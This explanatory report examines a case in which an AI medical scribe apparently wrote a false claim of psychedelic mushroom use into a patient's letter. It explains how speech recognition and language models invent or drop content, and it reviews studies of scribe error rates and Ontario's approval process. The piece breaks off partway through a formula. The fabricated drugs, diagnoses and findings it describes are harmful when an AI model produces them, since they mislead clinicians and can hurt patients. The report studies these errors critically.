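# The AI medical letter that falsely said a patient used psychedelic mushrooms

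## What happened to Rebecca Green, and where?

In August 2026 Rebecca Green told the Australian broadcaster ABC that a letter from her urologist contained a false statement that she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms, or taking them in very small amounts. The visit took place in Australia, and Green had agreed to let the urologist use an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note or letter. Green complained, and the urologist apologised and corrected the letter. Two Israeli news organisations, Ynet and Arutz Sheva, retold the story a few days later.

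### What an AI scribe does

An AI scribe picks up the conversation between doctor and patient through a microphone, usually the one in a phone, tablet or desktop computer. Speech-recognition software turns the sound into a word-for-word transcript. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then uses the transcript to draft a note, which may be a structured summary for the clinic's own files or a letter to another doctor. *Off the Record*, a discussion paper from the Australian campaign group Digital Rights Watch, describes this process and adds that none of the Australian vendors it reviewed disclose which AI models their products use.

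The draft note is newly written and can differ from the transcript in ways that a typed-up recording could not. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) also distinguishes scribes from verbatim transcription, and warns that the same input can produce different summaries as vendors change the underlying models.

A clinician reviews and approves a draft note, a step called sign-off, before it becomes part of the patient's record. RACGP's *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes* (2025), a fact sheet from the professional college of Australia's family doctors (general practitioners, or GPs), tells GPs to remove errors and add missing information before signing off. Any error left in the note can end up in other doctors' systems.

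Green complained about a fabrication, which is a statement in a draft that nothing in the visit supports. Many people in the field call this a "hallucination", as does HPCA's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025), a guidance page from the authority that supports the health professional councils of New South Wales. The other kind of error is an omission, which is something said in the visit that the note should contain but doesn't, such as a step in a treatment plan.

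Australian family doctors have taken up AI scribes quickly. In polls by newsGP, the college's news service, 22% of respondents were using them in their general practice in August 2024, and 40% were by November 2025 (Wisbey, 2025, *GPs’ AI scribe use doubles in one year*). These are percentages of the doctors who chose to answer, and Wisbey does not say how many did.

Reports soon dropped the qualification. Howden (2026) wrote in *AI tools for doctors* that around 40% of Australian GPs use scribes. *New report finds AI scribe industry operating with no meaningful oversight* (Digital Rights Watch, 2026), a press release of 28 July 2026, put the share at nearly half.

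The Medical Republic's *How many GPs are actually using AI scribes?* (2026) points out that newsGP asked about use "in your general practice", so a doctor could truthfully say yes because a colleague had a trial subscription. The Medical Republic and its survey partner Healthed asked 1,535 GPs whether they themselves used a scribe for consulting, and 18.7% said they did. Their October 2024 survey had found roughly 8%, on a looser question that probably overstated personal use. Use has therefore grown steeply on either measure, but one in five is a better guess than two in five for the share of GPs who rely on a scribe in their own consultations. Green's letter came from a specialist, and these surveys cover only family doctors, so they don't show how many urologists use the same tools.

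### The visit, the letter and the correction

Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, gives a detailed account of the case in English for Ynet, drawing on ABC's interview with Green. At her first appointment with the urologist, Green had to decide whether an AI system could document the conversation. She agreed without hesitation because she did not want to appear difficult or take up more of the doctor's time.

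That is a fairly weak form of consent, and it may be common. Digital Rights Watch questions whether patients can genuinely consent when the doctor has so much more power. In a newsGP poll that Wisbey cites, 88% of doctors said most patients are happy for them to use a scribe. But a patient who agrees to avoid being a nuisance would look just as happy to the doctor.

The Israeli reports also don't describe what Green heard about the tool before she agreed. In *Consent requirements for AI scribe tools*, written for the Australian medical indemnity insurer MDA National, Taylor (2026) advises doctors to tell patients that the scribe will listen and summarise, that the doctor will check the summary for accuracy, and what will happen to the transcript afterwards. Taylor warns that a sign in the waiting room is not enough.

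In March, Green had surgery for kidney stones. Afterwards she read a letter the urologist had sent to her family doctor, which said she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms. The letter also suggested that the mushrooms could explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. This made the error medically worse, because it presented the false detail to another doctor as a possible cause of a real symptom.

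Green told ABC that she was "gobsmacked and in tears", and that she had never taken mushrooms in her life. She was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that a mention of illegal drugs might harm her case. She also described the care as impersonal, and felt that the urologist did not know her well or fully understand what was wrong with her.

After Green complained, the urologist apologized and corrected the letter. In her reply, the urologist wrote that accurate records mattered to her, but that she had been unable to work out how the mushrooms got into the letter. She thought a mistake during dictation or transcription was the likely source, and she promised a review of her clinic's use of AI. She did not answer when ABC asked what had changed since the incident.

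Green thought a proper review before the letter went out could have caught the mistake. "I love AI, but the essential ingredient is the human," she told ABC. She felt lucky to have noticed the error and worried about patients who would miss similar errors in their own records.

### How an Australian case came to look Israeli

The Israeli articles' links to ABC's report date it to 14 August 2026. Ynet first published the story in Hebrew on the morning of 18 August, in גפן (2026), *הרופאה נתנה ל-AI לסכם את הביקור* ("The doctor let AI summarise the visit"), about six hours before the English article by the same reporter, Eitan Gefen. Arutz Sheva followed on 19 August with ערוץ 7's *ה-AI המציא שהמטופלת השתמשה בסמים* (2026) ("The AI invented that the patient used drugs"). A little over two hours later, its Russian edition repeated the account under the same headline in translation, in Кенер (2026),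 *ИИ придумал, что пациентка употребляла наркотики*.

Four articles appeared in three languages within about thirty hours, and all of them trace back to one ABC report. Each credits ABC for Green's words, and the details of the case match across all four, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence for what happened in the clinic. The link to the ABC report in Arutz Sheva's Hebrew article has a tag that marks visits from ChatGPT. Whoever prepared the article probably reached the ABC page through the chatbot, though the tag is not evidence that a chatbot wrote any of the text.

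A reader who saw only the top of the Ynet articles could easily take this for an Israeli case. Neither the headline nor the summary mentions Australia in either language, and the Australian network appears only some way into the story. The English summary ends with the news that Israeli health systems are already testing such tools. The Hebrew summary puts the patient's story next to a remark by Ran Balicer, head of innovation at the Israeli health fund Clalit, that every AI tool will make mistakes at some rate. The Hebrew article also calls Green Rivka, the Hebrew form of Rebecca and an ordinary name in Israel. Arutz Sheva made the location clearer by placing the appointment in Australia in the line under its headline and running the article in its world news section.

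The retelling also made the cause sound more certain. The urologist said only that the reference appeared to come from dictation or transcription, and that she could not tell how. In Ynet's English headline, the AI scribe put the mushrooms into the record, and in Arutz Sheva's headline, the AI invented them. Both headlines may be right, but they present as fact something that the one person known to have looked into the matter left open.

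### What the case rests on

The correspondence is the best-established part of the story. The urologist sent a letter containing the mushroom statement, and later apologised and issued a correction. She is unlikely to have done that if she still believed the statement, and no report shows her defending it. Doctor and patient therefore seem to agree that the letter was wrong, which removes the most obvious doubt about a complaint like this.

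Other parts of the story rest on Green's word, including why she agreed to the scribe, how she felt when she read the letter and what she feared for her compensation. She also says she has never used psychedelic mushrooms. That would be hard to prove, but nobody in the published accounts disputes it.

The link between the scribe and the error is an inference, though a reasonable one, since Green had agreed to the tool and the urologist promised to look again at how her clinic used AI. The word "dictation" leaves room for doubt, because it normally means a doctor speaking a letter aloud after the patient has gone, for software or a typist to write down. An error in that process could occur without a scribe that listened to the visit.

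The timing is also unclear. Green gave her consent at the first appointment, but according to Gefen's Hebrew version, the urologist sent the letter after the surgery. The Israeli accounts do not make clear whether the letter drew on a recording of that first appointment, a later conversation, dictation, or some combination of these.

The Israeli reports of the case do not name the urologist, the clinic or the scribe, and they include no response from the scribe's maker. They also omit the date of the first appointment and whether the family doctor had acted on the letter before the correction arrived.

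The most useful evidence would be the recording, the transcript and the draft note, but the Israeli articles mention none of them, and some may no longer exist. According to the RACGP, most scribe providers do not store the audio, so neither doctor nor patient can listen to it later. Taylor notes that some products never store transcripts, while others keep them for a set time or indefinitely. If the urologist's product kept neither audio nor transcript, she could check the letter only against her own memory of the visit, which would help explain why she could not find the cause.

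An investigator could compare the audio with the transcript to see whether the mushrooms first appeared when the software turned speech into text or when the language model wrote the letter. The draft note would show whether the false sentence was in front of the urologist at sign-off. Green believes that the human review failed. The published accounts do not establish whether the urologist read the letter before it went to the family doctor.

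## How can an AI scribe record something nobody said?

The urologist traced the mushroom statement only as far as "dictation or transcription", which covers several different operations. An AI scribe is usually a chain of programs, each working on the output of the one before. In *For the record* (2026), a review for dentists, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues note that a single recording can yield letters and referrals as well as the note. Each stage between the microphone and the patient's record has its own typical errors. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that errors in the transcript compound when the language model writes the note.

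### From the room to the transcript

An AI scribe starts with an audio recording of the visit. At OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, a cardiologist opens the patient's chart on the desktop and starts recording on a phone, which is used only as a microphone. Meijer and de Jong (2026) report in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* that the phone uploads the audio when the visit ends and that a draft note appears in the chart 15 to 60 seconds later. Problems with the recording are mostly physical, such as a distant microphone, a noisy room, or two people talking at once. The recording can also pick up unrelated speech if someone starts it early or forgets to stop it.

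Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, tested Google's NotebookLM on recordings of 12 practice visits in which medical students examined trained actors. They compared its transcripts with ones a physician had typed by hand. They also had people re-enact six of the visits in a quiet room, close to a better microphone and without talking over each other. The transcripts of these re-enactments had fewer errors, but still had some.

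The software also has to assign each stretch of speech to a speaker, a task called diarisation, which many products do together with the transcription. An average visit in Nolan and Burke's study had 206 changes of speaker. The software made errors at 15 of them and attributed 48 words to the wrong person. Most of these errors were harmless, but about five per visit changed the meaning. A doctor's question or small talk can become a patient's statement this way. One doctor quoted in *AI scribes in practice*, a page from the Australian medical insurer Avant, had mentioned being away the following week, and the scribe attributed the holiday to the patient.

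The main product of this stage is the text itself. Researchers usually score it by word error rate, which counts three kinds of mistake against a correct transcript:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

In Nolan and Burke's study, the average visit's transcript had 22 substitutions, 51 deletions and 9 insertions in 2,226 words, an error rate of just under 4%. That compares well with the rate of around 6% that O'Kane and colleagues give for professional human transcribers. Even so, about 19 errors per visit changed the meaning of a word or phrase, and eight of those involved medical terms. Telling the program which medical terms to expect made no difference. The program lost or replaced 7.2% of the words spoken by the actors playing patients, compared with 1.9% of the students' words.

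Losing one word can reverse an answer. In an example from *WER is Unaware* (2025), a doctor asks whether the patient's eye is painful, and the patient replies that it's not painful, just a bit gritty. The transcript keeps only "Well it's painful". O´Kane and colleagues found that speech recognition often drops or garbles "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be the only yes or no a patient gives. Systems can also get numbers wrong. One changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to a minimum of ten minutes.

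The word error rate is a poor measure of this risk, because it counts a lost "um" and a lost "not" equally. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, tested this on 272 simulated visits. They added background noise to each recording and ran the clean and noisy versions through the same speech recogniser and language model. Mild office, cafeteria and traffic noise raised the word error rate only from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of outputs that an AI judge graded as unsafe doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. In the paper's examples, the three or four flights of stairs a patient could climb before getting breathless became three or four steps, and two hours of intense pain became two days.

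AI scribes are particularly prone to getting drug names wrong, because these names are rare in ordinary speech and often sound like strings of more common words. Meijer and de Jong saw their scribe replace *pantoprazole*, a drug that reduces stomach acid, with *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", a substitution they say no human scribe would make.

### Words from silence

Speech recognition can also produce text where nobody was speaking. Most of the research on this concerns Whisper, an OpenAI speech-recognition model that many medical centres have used. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported content, and roughly 38% of those included potentially harmful or misleading statements. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), which summarises their results, adds that the problem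 was worse in recordings with long pauses.

Garance Burke of the Associated Press discussed an example of OpenAI's Whisper model inventing speech in a PBS interview by Yang and Young in January 2025. The speaker had said only that after she got the telephone, he began to pray. Whisper inserted a rambling passage about catching a cold and getting a shirt that included the words "kill me". OpenAI told PBS that it was working to reduce such errors and that it recommended against using the open-source model in high-risk domains.

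Later researchers isolated the effect by giving Whisper recordings with no speech in them, so any text it produced was fabricated. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that certain phrases recurred. One large version of the model produced text for 40.3% of their inputs, and this text often consisted of repeated acknowledgements, applause markers or phrases in the style of film subtitles. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% for the same version on a different set of sounds, so the figure depends heavily on which noises the testers choose. They reduced it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

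Barański and colleagues' simpler remedy was to compile the recurring phrases and delete them from finished transcripts. That works on stock phrases but would probably miss a one-off sentence with medical content. Jiang and colleagues, who also used Whisper, found such sentences after adding noise to the audio of a visit about an aching ankle. The transcript contained a question about blood in the stool and the sentence "I take Metformin", which refers to a diabetes drug.

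The Whisper research shows that a fabrication can arise during speech recognition, before a language model starts on the note. No published account names the speech recogniser in the urologist's scribe, so the research can't establish whether this happened with Green's letter.

### Why garbled words come out as fluent sentences

The language model receives the transcript, written instructions and, usually, a template with headings to fill. It was trained largely to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, and it writes a note the same way, one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible continuation, given the instructions, the transcript and the draft so far. After "the patient is taking", the name of a medicine is far more probable than nonsense. If the transcript contains nonsense at that point, the most probable continuation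 is often a real term that resembles the nonsense or fits the surrounding words.

Users often want an AI to correct a transcript by writing a word that isn't in it. In *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026), Whisper transcribed part of a talk on fasting as "something called a topogy". A Google model, instructed to correct the spelling and add nothing new, changed "a topogy" to "autophagy", the process by which cells break down and reuse their own parts. The correction was right, and the researchers had made it easier by listing autophagy among the expected terms.

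When the prediction is wrong, the same process produces a wrong term just as smoothly. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations. In one note, Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. In another, the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps became nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. The finished notes do not show whether the speech recogniser or the language model made the swap. In both cases the error is a real medicine where a medicine belongs, so it is much harder to spot than a mention of plant care.

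In Meijer and de Jong's other example, both programs seem to have contributed to the error. The cardiologists' drug was *nebivolol*, which slows the heart and lowers blood pressure, but the draft note read *patient rapporteert geen lol*, "patient reports no fun". Meijer and de Jong do not trace how this happened. Speech recognition probably turned the end of the drug's name into the everyday words *geen lol*. The language model then probably attributed those words to the patient by adding "patient reports", a phrase that clinical notes use for complaints but people in a consulting room do not normally say.

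Nothing in the wording marks such a sentence as doubtful. A human typist who couldn't make out a word might leave a gap or a question mark, but a language model generates correct and incorrect sentences by the same procedure, in the same confident clinical style. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives the example of a speech recogniser that outputs "hypotension" (low blood pressure) when the clinician said "hypertension" (high blood pressure). The language model then writes a coherent history of the wrong condition. Speech recognisers can attach a confidence score to each word, but a plain transcript omits these scores. The paper argues that scribes should keep them and highlight the words with low scores for the person checking.

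### What the language model adds by itself

A perfect transcript would not prevent every fabrication. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) gave a language model written transcripts of mock consultations, so speech recognition played no part. Doctors checked every sentence of the resulting notes and found 191 that the transcripts did not support. Of these, 82 were outright inventions, 56 got a negation wrong, 33 were errors of context, and 20 were errors about causes.

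Templates are one source of these errors. A template that Asgari and colleagues tested has a section for social history, including smoking, alcohol and drug use. This section gives the model a place to put a statement about drugs even if the subject never came up, which is why the prompts included an instruction to write "not mentioned" or leave the section out. The products that Fox and colleagues tested sometimes filled in missing information. Where a patient's name was inaudible, one note called the patient Gemzar, the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin.

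The model may also add details that usually accompany the facts it has. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, a model working from interview notes wrote that a patient with depression had disturbed sleep, although the notes did not mention sleep. Many depressed patients sleep badly, so the addition looks reasonable, but it was still a fabrication. Two of the scribes in Fox and colleagues' study included physical examination findings in their notes of telephone calls. During one of those calls, the clinician had said that an examination was impossible.

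Sometimes a scribe records something that was mentioned but gets its status wrong. In Fox and colleagues' material, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. One scribe recorded the splint as applied. It had received the transcript as text, so the error arose in the drafting. At OLVG, a patient told the cardiologist about past cancer treatment, and the draft included advice to continue chemotherapy.

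Some scribes draw on the patient's chart as well as the conversation. Meijer and de Jong value this because the model can then match a spoken "diuretic" to the patient's prescription for furosemide. A note can therefore properly include details that nobody said during the visit. An old mistake in the chart could also reach a new note this way.

The instructions given to the model make a large difference to how many unsupported statements it produces. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups on 25 consultations each. One revision of the prompt cut the number of serious unsupported statements from four to one. Another set-up, in which the model first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from it, produced 25 such statements. One of their prompts forbade the model to add or relate causes for a medical condition unless the physician had stated them. That rule is directly relevant to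 Green's letter, which suggested that mushrooms had caused bleeding.

A newer design skips the transcript. In *Speech-to-SOAP*, Ugan, Retkowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write structured notes directly from the audio. This saves time and preserves sounds such as coughing, but it also removes the text that would show whether an error arose in recognizing the speech or in writing the note.

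### Editing and the letter

A clinician can correct earlier errors at sign-off, but anything they type or dictate into the draft can introduce new ones. In one comparison that O'Kane and colleagues cite, most scribes required the clinician to copy the text and paste it into the patient's record. A clinician with two patients' files open can paste it into the wrong one. Afterward, a reader can't tell which sentences came from the software and which from the doctor unless the system logs edits.

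An AI scribe may draft a letter to another doctor in a second step, using a letter template and either the transcript or the finished note. If it works from a note that already contains an error, it receives that error as an established fact. Letters also tend to explain more than notes do. A note can list a finding and a habit on separate lines, while a letter may need a sentence that connects them, and a model or a doctor writing that sentence could add a link that didn't exist.

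### Possible routes to the mushroom statement

In the original ABC report, *Error by AI scribe during medical appointment leaves patient devastated*, Cockburn (2026) calls the document a post-operative letter and writes that the AI scribe made the claim up, but cites no recording, transcript or draft. At least five explanations remain possible, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible route | What the records would show | Where to look |
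|---|---|---|
| A misheard word in the visit | The audio has different words, or only noise, where the transcript has mushrooms | Audio and transcript of the visit |
| An error in later dictation | The visit's transcript has no mushrooms, and the doctor's dictation has different words where the typed version has them | Audio of the dictation and the text made from it |
| An inference by the language model | The transcript matches the audio and does not support the claim, but the first draft contains it | Transcript and first draft |
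| Text from another patient | The statement is true of someone else at the clinic | Edit log, the other patient's file, or a second patient's voice on the audio |
| A human slip | The first draft is clean, and a person typed, pasted or spoke the words afterwards | First draft, edit log and any dictation |

The Dutch examples make a misheard word credible, since an uncommon medical term can turn into ordinary words unrelated to medicine. Somebody may also have actually mentioned mushrooms. The urologist may have asked about drugs, and the transcript may have lost Green's "no" or attributed the question to her. Neither Cockburn nor Gefen reports whether the subject came up.

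The letter also offered mushrooms as a possible reason for the earlier bleeding around Green's kidney, which a misheard word alone does not explain. Perhaps the urologist said that another substance, such as a blood thinner, might have caused the bleeding, and the software replaced its name with mushrooms. In that case, the audio would include the causal remark about that substance. Perhaps the transcript contained the false mushrooms and the real bleeding as separate items, and the language model joined them. The link would then first appear in the draft. Or the urologist may have seen mushrooms in the draft, believed it, and added the explanation herself in good faith, which an edit log would show.

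Dictation would fit the timing, since the letter followed an operation. It could also account for the whole passage, since a doctor dictating a letter to a colleague would naturally explain a symptom, and one wrong word could change the cause. The urologist's promise to review her use of AI is consistent with dictation, because O'Kane and colleagues describe products that accept both dictation and live conversation. The dictation software and the AI scribe may have been the same program.

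An inference by the model would explain the causal link better than it would explain the mushrooms. Models filling in unstated details tend to add typical ones, such as poor sleep in a depressed patient, and microdosing is hardly typical of someone with kidney stones. But models can also produce unusual details, such as a patient called Gemzar.

Text from another patient could explain the whole passage if that patient had also had bleeding around a kidney. Otherwise it would explain only the mention of mushrooms. Fox and colleagues sorted most of the errors they confirmed into 17 groups, none of which was for material from someone else's visit. However, their test was unlikely to reveal such errors, because they gave the scribes one consultation at a time and no patient records.

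Human error is the possible explanation that has received the least coverage, perhaps because it makes a less interesting story. The urologist could have confused two patients while writing, or a staff member could have pasted a paragraph into the wrong letter. Doctors made such mistakes long before they had AI scribes, and one doctor quoted by Avant concedes that dictated reports used to need careful checking too.

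Even if the audio is gone, as it would be after a week at OLVG, a saved first draft would show whether the mushroom sentence was there from the start or entered later, during editing, in a separate dictation or when the letter was written.

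## How often do AI scribes get the record wrong?

About one AI-drafted note in three contains at least one error, according to the two most relevant counts. Doctors in an American pilot judged that about one draft in twenty contained an error that could seriously harm the patient if left uncorrected. These figures cover drafts before sign-off, so they don't show how many errors doctors then catch. They also depend heavily on how the researchers counted errors. Using other standards, reviewers have found errors in anywhere from 6% to 97% of AI-written notes.

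### Errors that patients and doctors have reported

In its July 2026 discussion paper, Digital Rights Watch listed several errors like the one in Green's letter. A scribe recorded a patient's breast cancer on the wrong side. In one letter, a missing "not" meant that a patient was wrongly described as having epilepsy. Another patient said no when asked about chest pain, and the scribe wrote yes. The examples came from the insurer Avant, which had gathered them from people at a webinar.

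On 31 August the Guardian reported a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. Stanciuc (2026) retells its cases in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient heard that they had the condition. Another scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to keep taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. In other cases, a scribe swapped two drugs with similar names, and a summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

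The Prozac case is the most similar to Green's, since both patients found a substance in their records that they say should not have been there. The error in the migraine case was an omission, which a patient is less likely to notice.

Cases like these show which errors happen but not how often, because neither collection includes the number of notes the scribes had written. Stanciuc reports that 27 different scribes are in use in England's health service, so a few errors could come from a very large number of visits.

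Reported cases are also a skewed sample, because people volunteer the errors they remember, and a cancer recorded in the wrong breast is more memorable than a wrong date. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) explains that the research began after patients told local branches that scribes were causing errors, so it started from people who already had a complaint. Most errors probably go unreported, though, because a patient has to read the letter, spot the mistake and tell somebody. Even then, the patient may not know whether the software or the doctor made the mistake, as in Green's case.

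### The same visits, played to several scribes

Researchers can avoid these problems by giving scribes a visit whose contents the researchers already know, then checking everything in the note. Fox and colleagues ran the most recent test of this kind, generating notes in June and August 2026. The three products they tested wrote 565 notes from 142 consultations, as one product wrote two versions of each note.

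AI did most of the checking. One model reviewed every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error on each of the first eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the transcript, with instructions to reject any proposed error they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes checked.

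The 618 findings include repeats, because different passes often caught the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors. More than two-thirds of the notes had no confirmed finding, while one had 18.

The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. The next largest group consisted of invented names and sexes, including a patient who introduced himself as John Smith and was described as "a 32-year-old woman". The scribes also replaced vague times with exact ones, such as a calendar date for pain that "started yesterday".

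Some of these errors would be less likely in a clinic. The researchers gave the scribes no patient records, so the software had no name or sex to copy, and a scribe in clinical use would have the date of the visit. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the error rate per note falls to 24.8%. That is a reasonable lower figure for a scribe connected to the patient's chart, although nobody has tested whether the connection would prevent all these errors or introduce others.

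The overall error rate also depends on the mix of consultations tested. Fox and colleagues found errors in 43.4% of notes from recorded British family-practice consultations, in which real doctors spoke to actors. For the scenarios they wrote themselves, the rates were 18.3% and 13.5%.

A physician among the authors checked a sample of 21 findings and upheld 20, and an independent clinician checked a sample of 12 and upheld all of them. The count is therefore unlikely to be mostly false alarms, though 33 findings is a small sample and people asked to check a flagged error may be inclined to accept it.

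The authors also have a commercial interest. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so a paper showing that scribes need careful evaluation is useful to their employer. They used none of Composo's commercial products in the count, and they published the findings, the instructions to the models and the evidence from the transcripts. They did not publish the scribes' notes or name the products, so an outsider can repeat the method but can't fully recheck the results.

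Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, tested four commercial scribes and one free one between December 2024 and February 2025. They played recordings of 14 simulated visits on a laptop to a phone about a foot away in a quiet room. They then checked each note against a list of the details that clinical experts had said belonged in it.

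On average, 26.3% of the details were missing or wrong, or about 16 errors per note. Roughly three-quarters of the errors were omissions. The free scribe had errors in 46.1% of details, compared with 16.7% to 23.3% for the commercial products.

Two clinicians also rated the possible consequences and found an average of three errors per note that could cause moderate to severe harm. In the worst example, a doctor planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start an antibiotic. In the free scribe's note, the plan was to consider admission and give antibiotics only if an infection was confirmed. Two of the scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

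All five scribes got the same 35.8% of the details right and the same 4.3% wrong. Results for the rest varied by product. Most errors were therefore avoidable, in the sense that at least one other scribe handled the same words correctly.

### How Ontario approved 20 scribes

The Canadian province of Ontario ran a similar test before approving scribes for its doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) examines how the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, chose them. The agency gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals from two provincial health organisations assessed the resulting notes.

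The auditors read the assessors' comments on the 20 products that won approval, and every product had at least one type of inaccuracy:

| Problem | Approved products affected |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Fabricated information | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 of 20 |

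The fabrications included referrals for therapy and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes contained "no masses found" or listed the patient as having anxiety, although neither subject had come up. A false "no masses found" is particularly dangerous because a later doctor could assume somebody had checked.

These figures count products rather than notes. Nine of the 20 products (45%) fabricated something, but each product generated two notes. Those nine may have done so in one note or both, so between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (about 23% to 45%) contained a fabrication.

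The figures for omissions are ambiguous in the same way. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports that 30% of products produced incomplete notes, which corresponds to the six products that missed something in both tests. Counting products that missed something in either test gives 85%.

Supply Ontario's test may have made the products look more accurate than they are. Supply Ontario sent the recordings to the vendors, who generated the notes themselves and returned them. Vendors had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. The Auditor General of Ontario describes this as a risk but does not report that any vendor did it.

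Accuracy also had little influence on which vendors were approved. It was worth 20 of the 530 available points, or about 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. The approved vendors scored an average of 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Vendors needed 371 points overall, but there was no minimum for any one criterion, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still been approved.

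Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It argued that the scored criteria and mandatory requirements together already gave them enough weight. But in the first stage, vendors only had to declare that they met the mandatory requirements, so the requirements were a weak substitute for a test. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future and to consider live demonstrations.

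The scoring did not require a scribe to pass a demanding accuracy test to be approved, though a doctor in Ontario could easily assume it did. The results also apply only to tools in use up to the summer of 2025, according to the C.D. Howe Institute, and vendors have probably changed many of the products since.

### What doctors found in their own drafts

Simulated visits make it easier to check a scribe's notes, but they can't show how scribes perform with ordinary patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. The 31 participating doctors used the same AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit.

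They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, fabrications in 11.5%, and real statements that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%. The doctors had no concerns about 68% of the drafts and found at least one problem in the other 32%. The 32% figure is very close to the main figure from Fox and colleagues, but the methods are so different that the match may well be a coincidence.

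The doctors also rated how much harm each error could do if it stayed in the note, on a scale from 0 to 5. The paper reports that 5.3% of drafts had an error rated 4 or 5, which matches its detailed results of 23 such errors across 19 of the 356 drafts. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

The doctors were rating drafts that they could still correct, so the 5.3% does not measure the share of patients who came to harm or the share of signed notes with a dangerous error. The examples include a note that wrongly said a patient had diabetes and another that told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin.

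Fabrications were less common than omissions but more often serious. Doctors rated nine of the 41 fabrications 4 or 5, compared with seven of the 64 omissions. In a study that Digital Rights Watch cites, omissions made up 83.8% of errors, but fabrications and factual mistakes were again more often clinically serious. In the California pilot, about one draft in 40 contained a fabrication that its own doctor considered a serious risk.

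Errors like the one in Green's letter might not have counted as serious. One draft wrongly said that a patient was on methadone, which doctors often prescribe for opioid addiction, and the doctor rated this error 3. Another included advice on substance abuse that the doctor had never given, and it received a 0, which appears to count as no concern in the paper's totals. Green worried about her compensation claim as well as her treatment, and a doctor judging a draft shortly after a visit could easily overlook harm to a claim.

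Taylor and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. The doctors had volunteered to use the scribe early, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes they had agreed to. Each doctor rated notes from their own visits, and no second reviewer compared the notes with transcripts. A doctor who misremembered a conversation could have missed an error, so the true share of drafts with a problem may be higher than 32%.

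### Why the figures differ so much

Reported rates of fabrication in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study such summaries. The lowest figure matches the result from Asgari and colleagues' experiments with written transcripts, described in the previous section. Much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers count and what they divide it by.

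| Study | Material | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Written transcripts of mock consultations | Sentences in the notes that the transcript did not support | 1.47% |
| Anderson and colleagues | 14 simulated visits, five scribes | Expected details that were missing or wrong | 26.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 142 recorded or scripted visits, three scribes | Notes with at least one confirmed error | 31.3% |
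| Taylor and colleagues | 356 real visits, one scribe | Notes with at least one problem, according to the doctor | 32% |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Two simulated visits, 20 approved scribes | Products with at least one type of inaccuracy | 100% |

**Sentences and notes.** An error rate of 1.47% sounds tiny beside 31.3%, but a note has many sentences and each is a chance to go wrong. If every sentence has the same probability *p* of containing a fabrication, and errors occur independently, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is:

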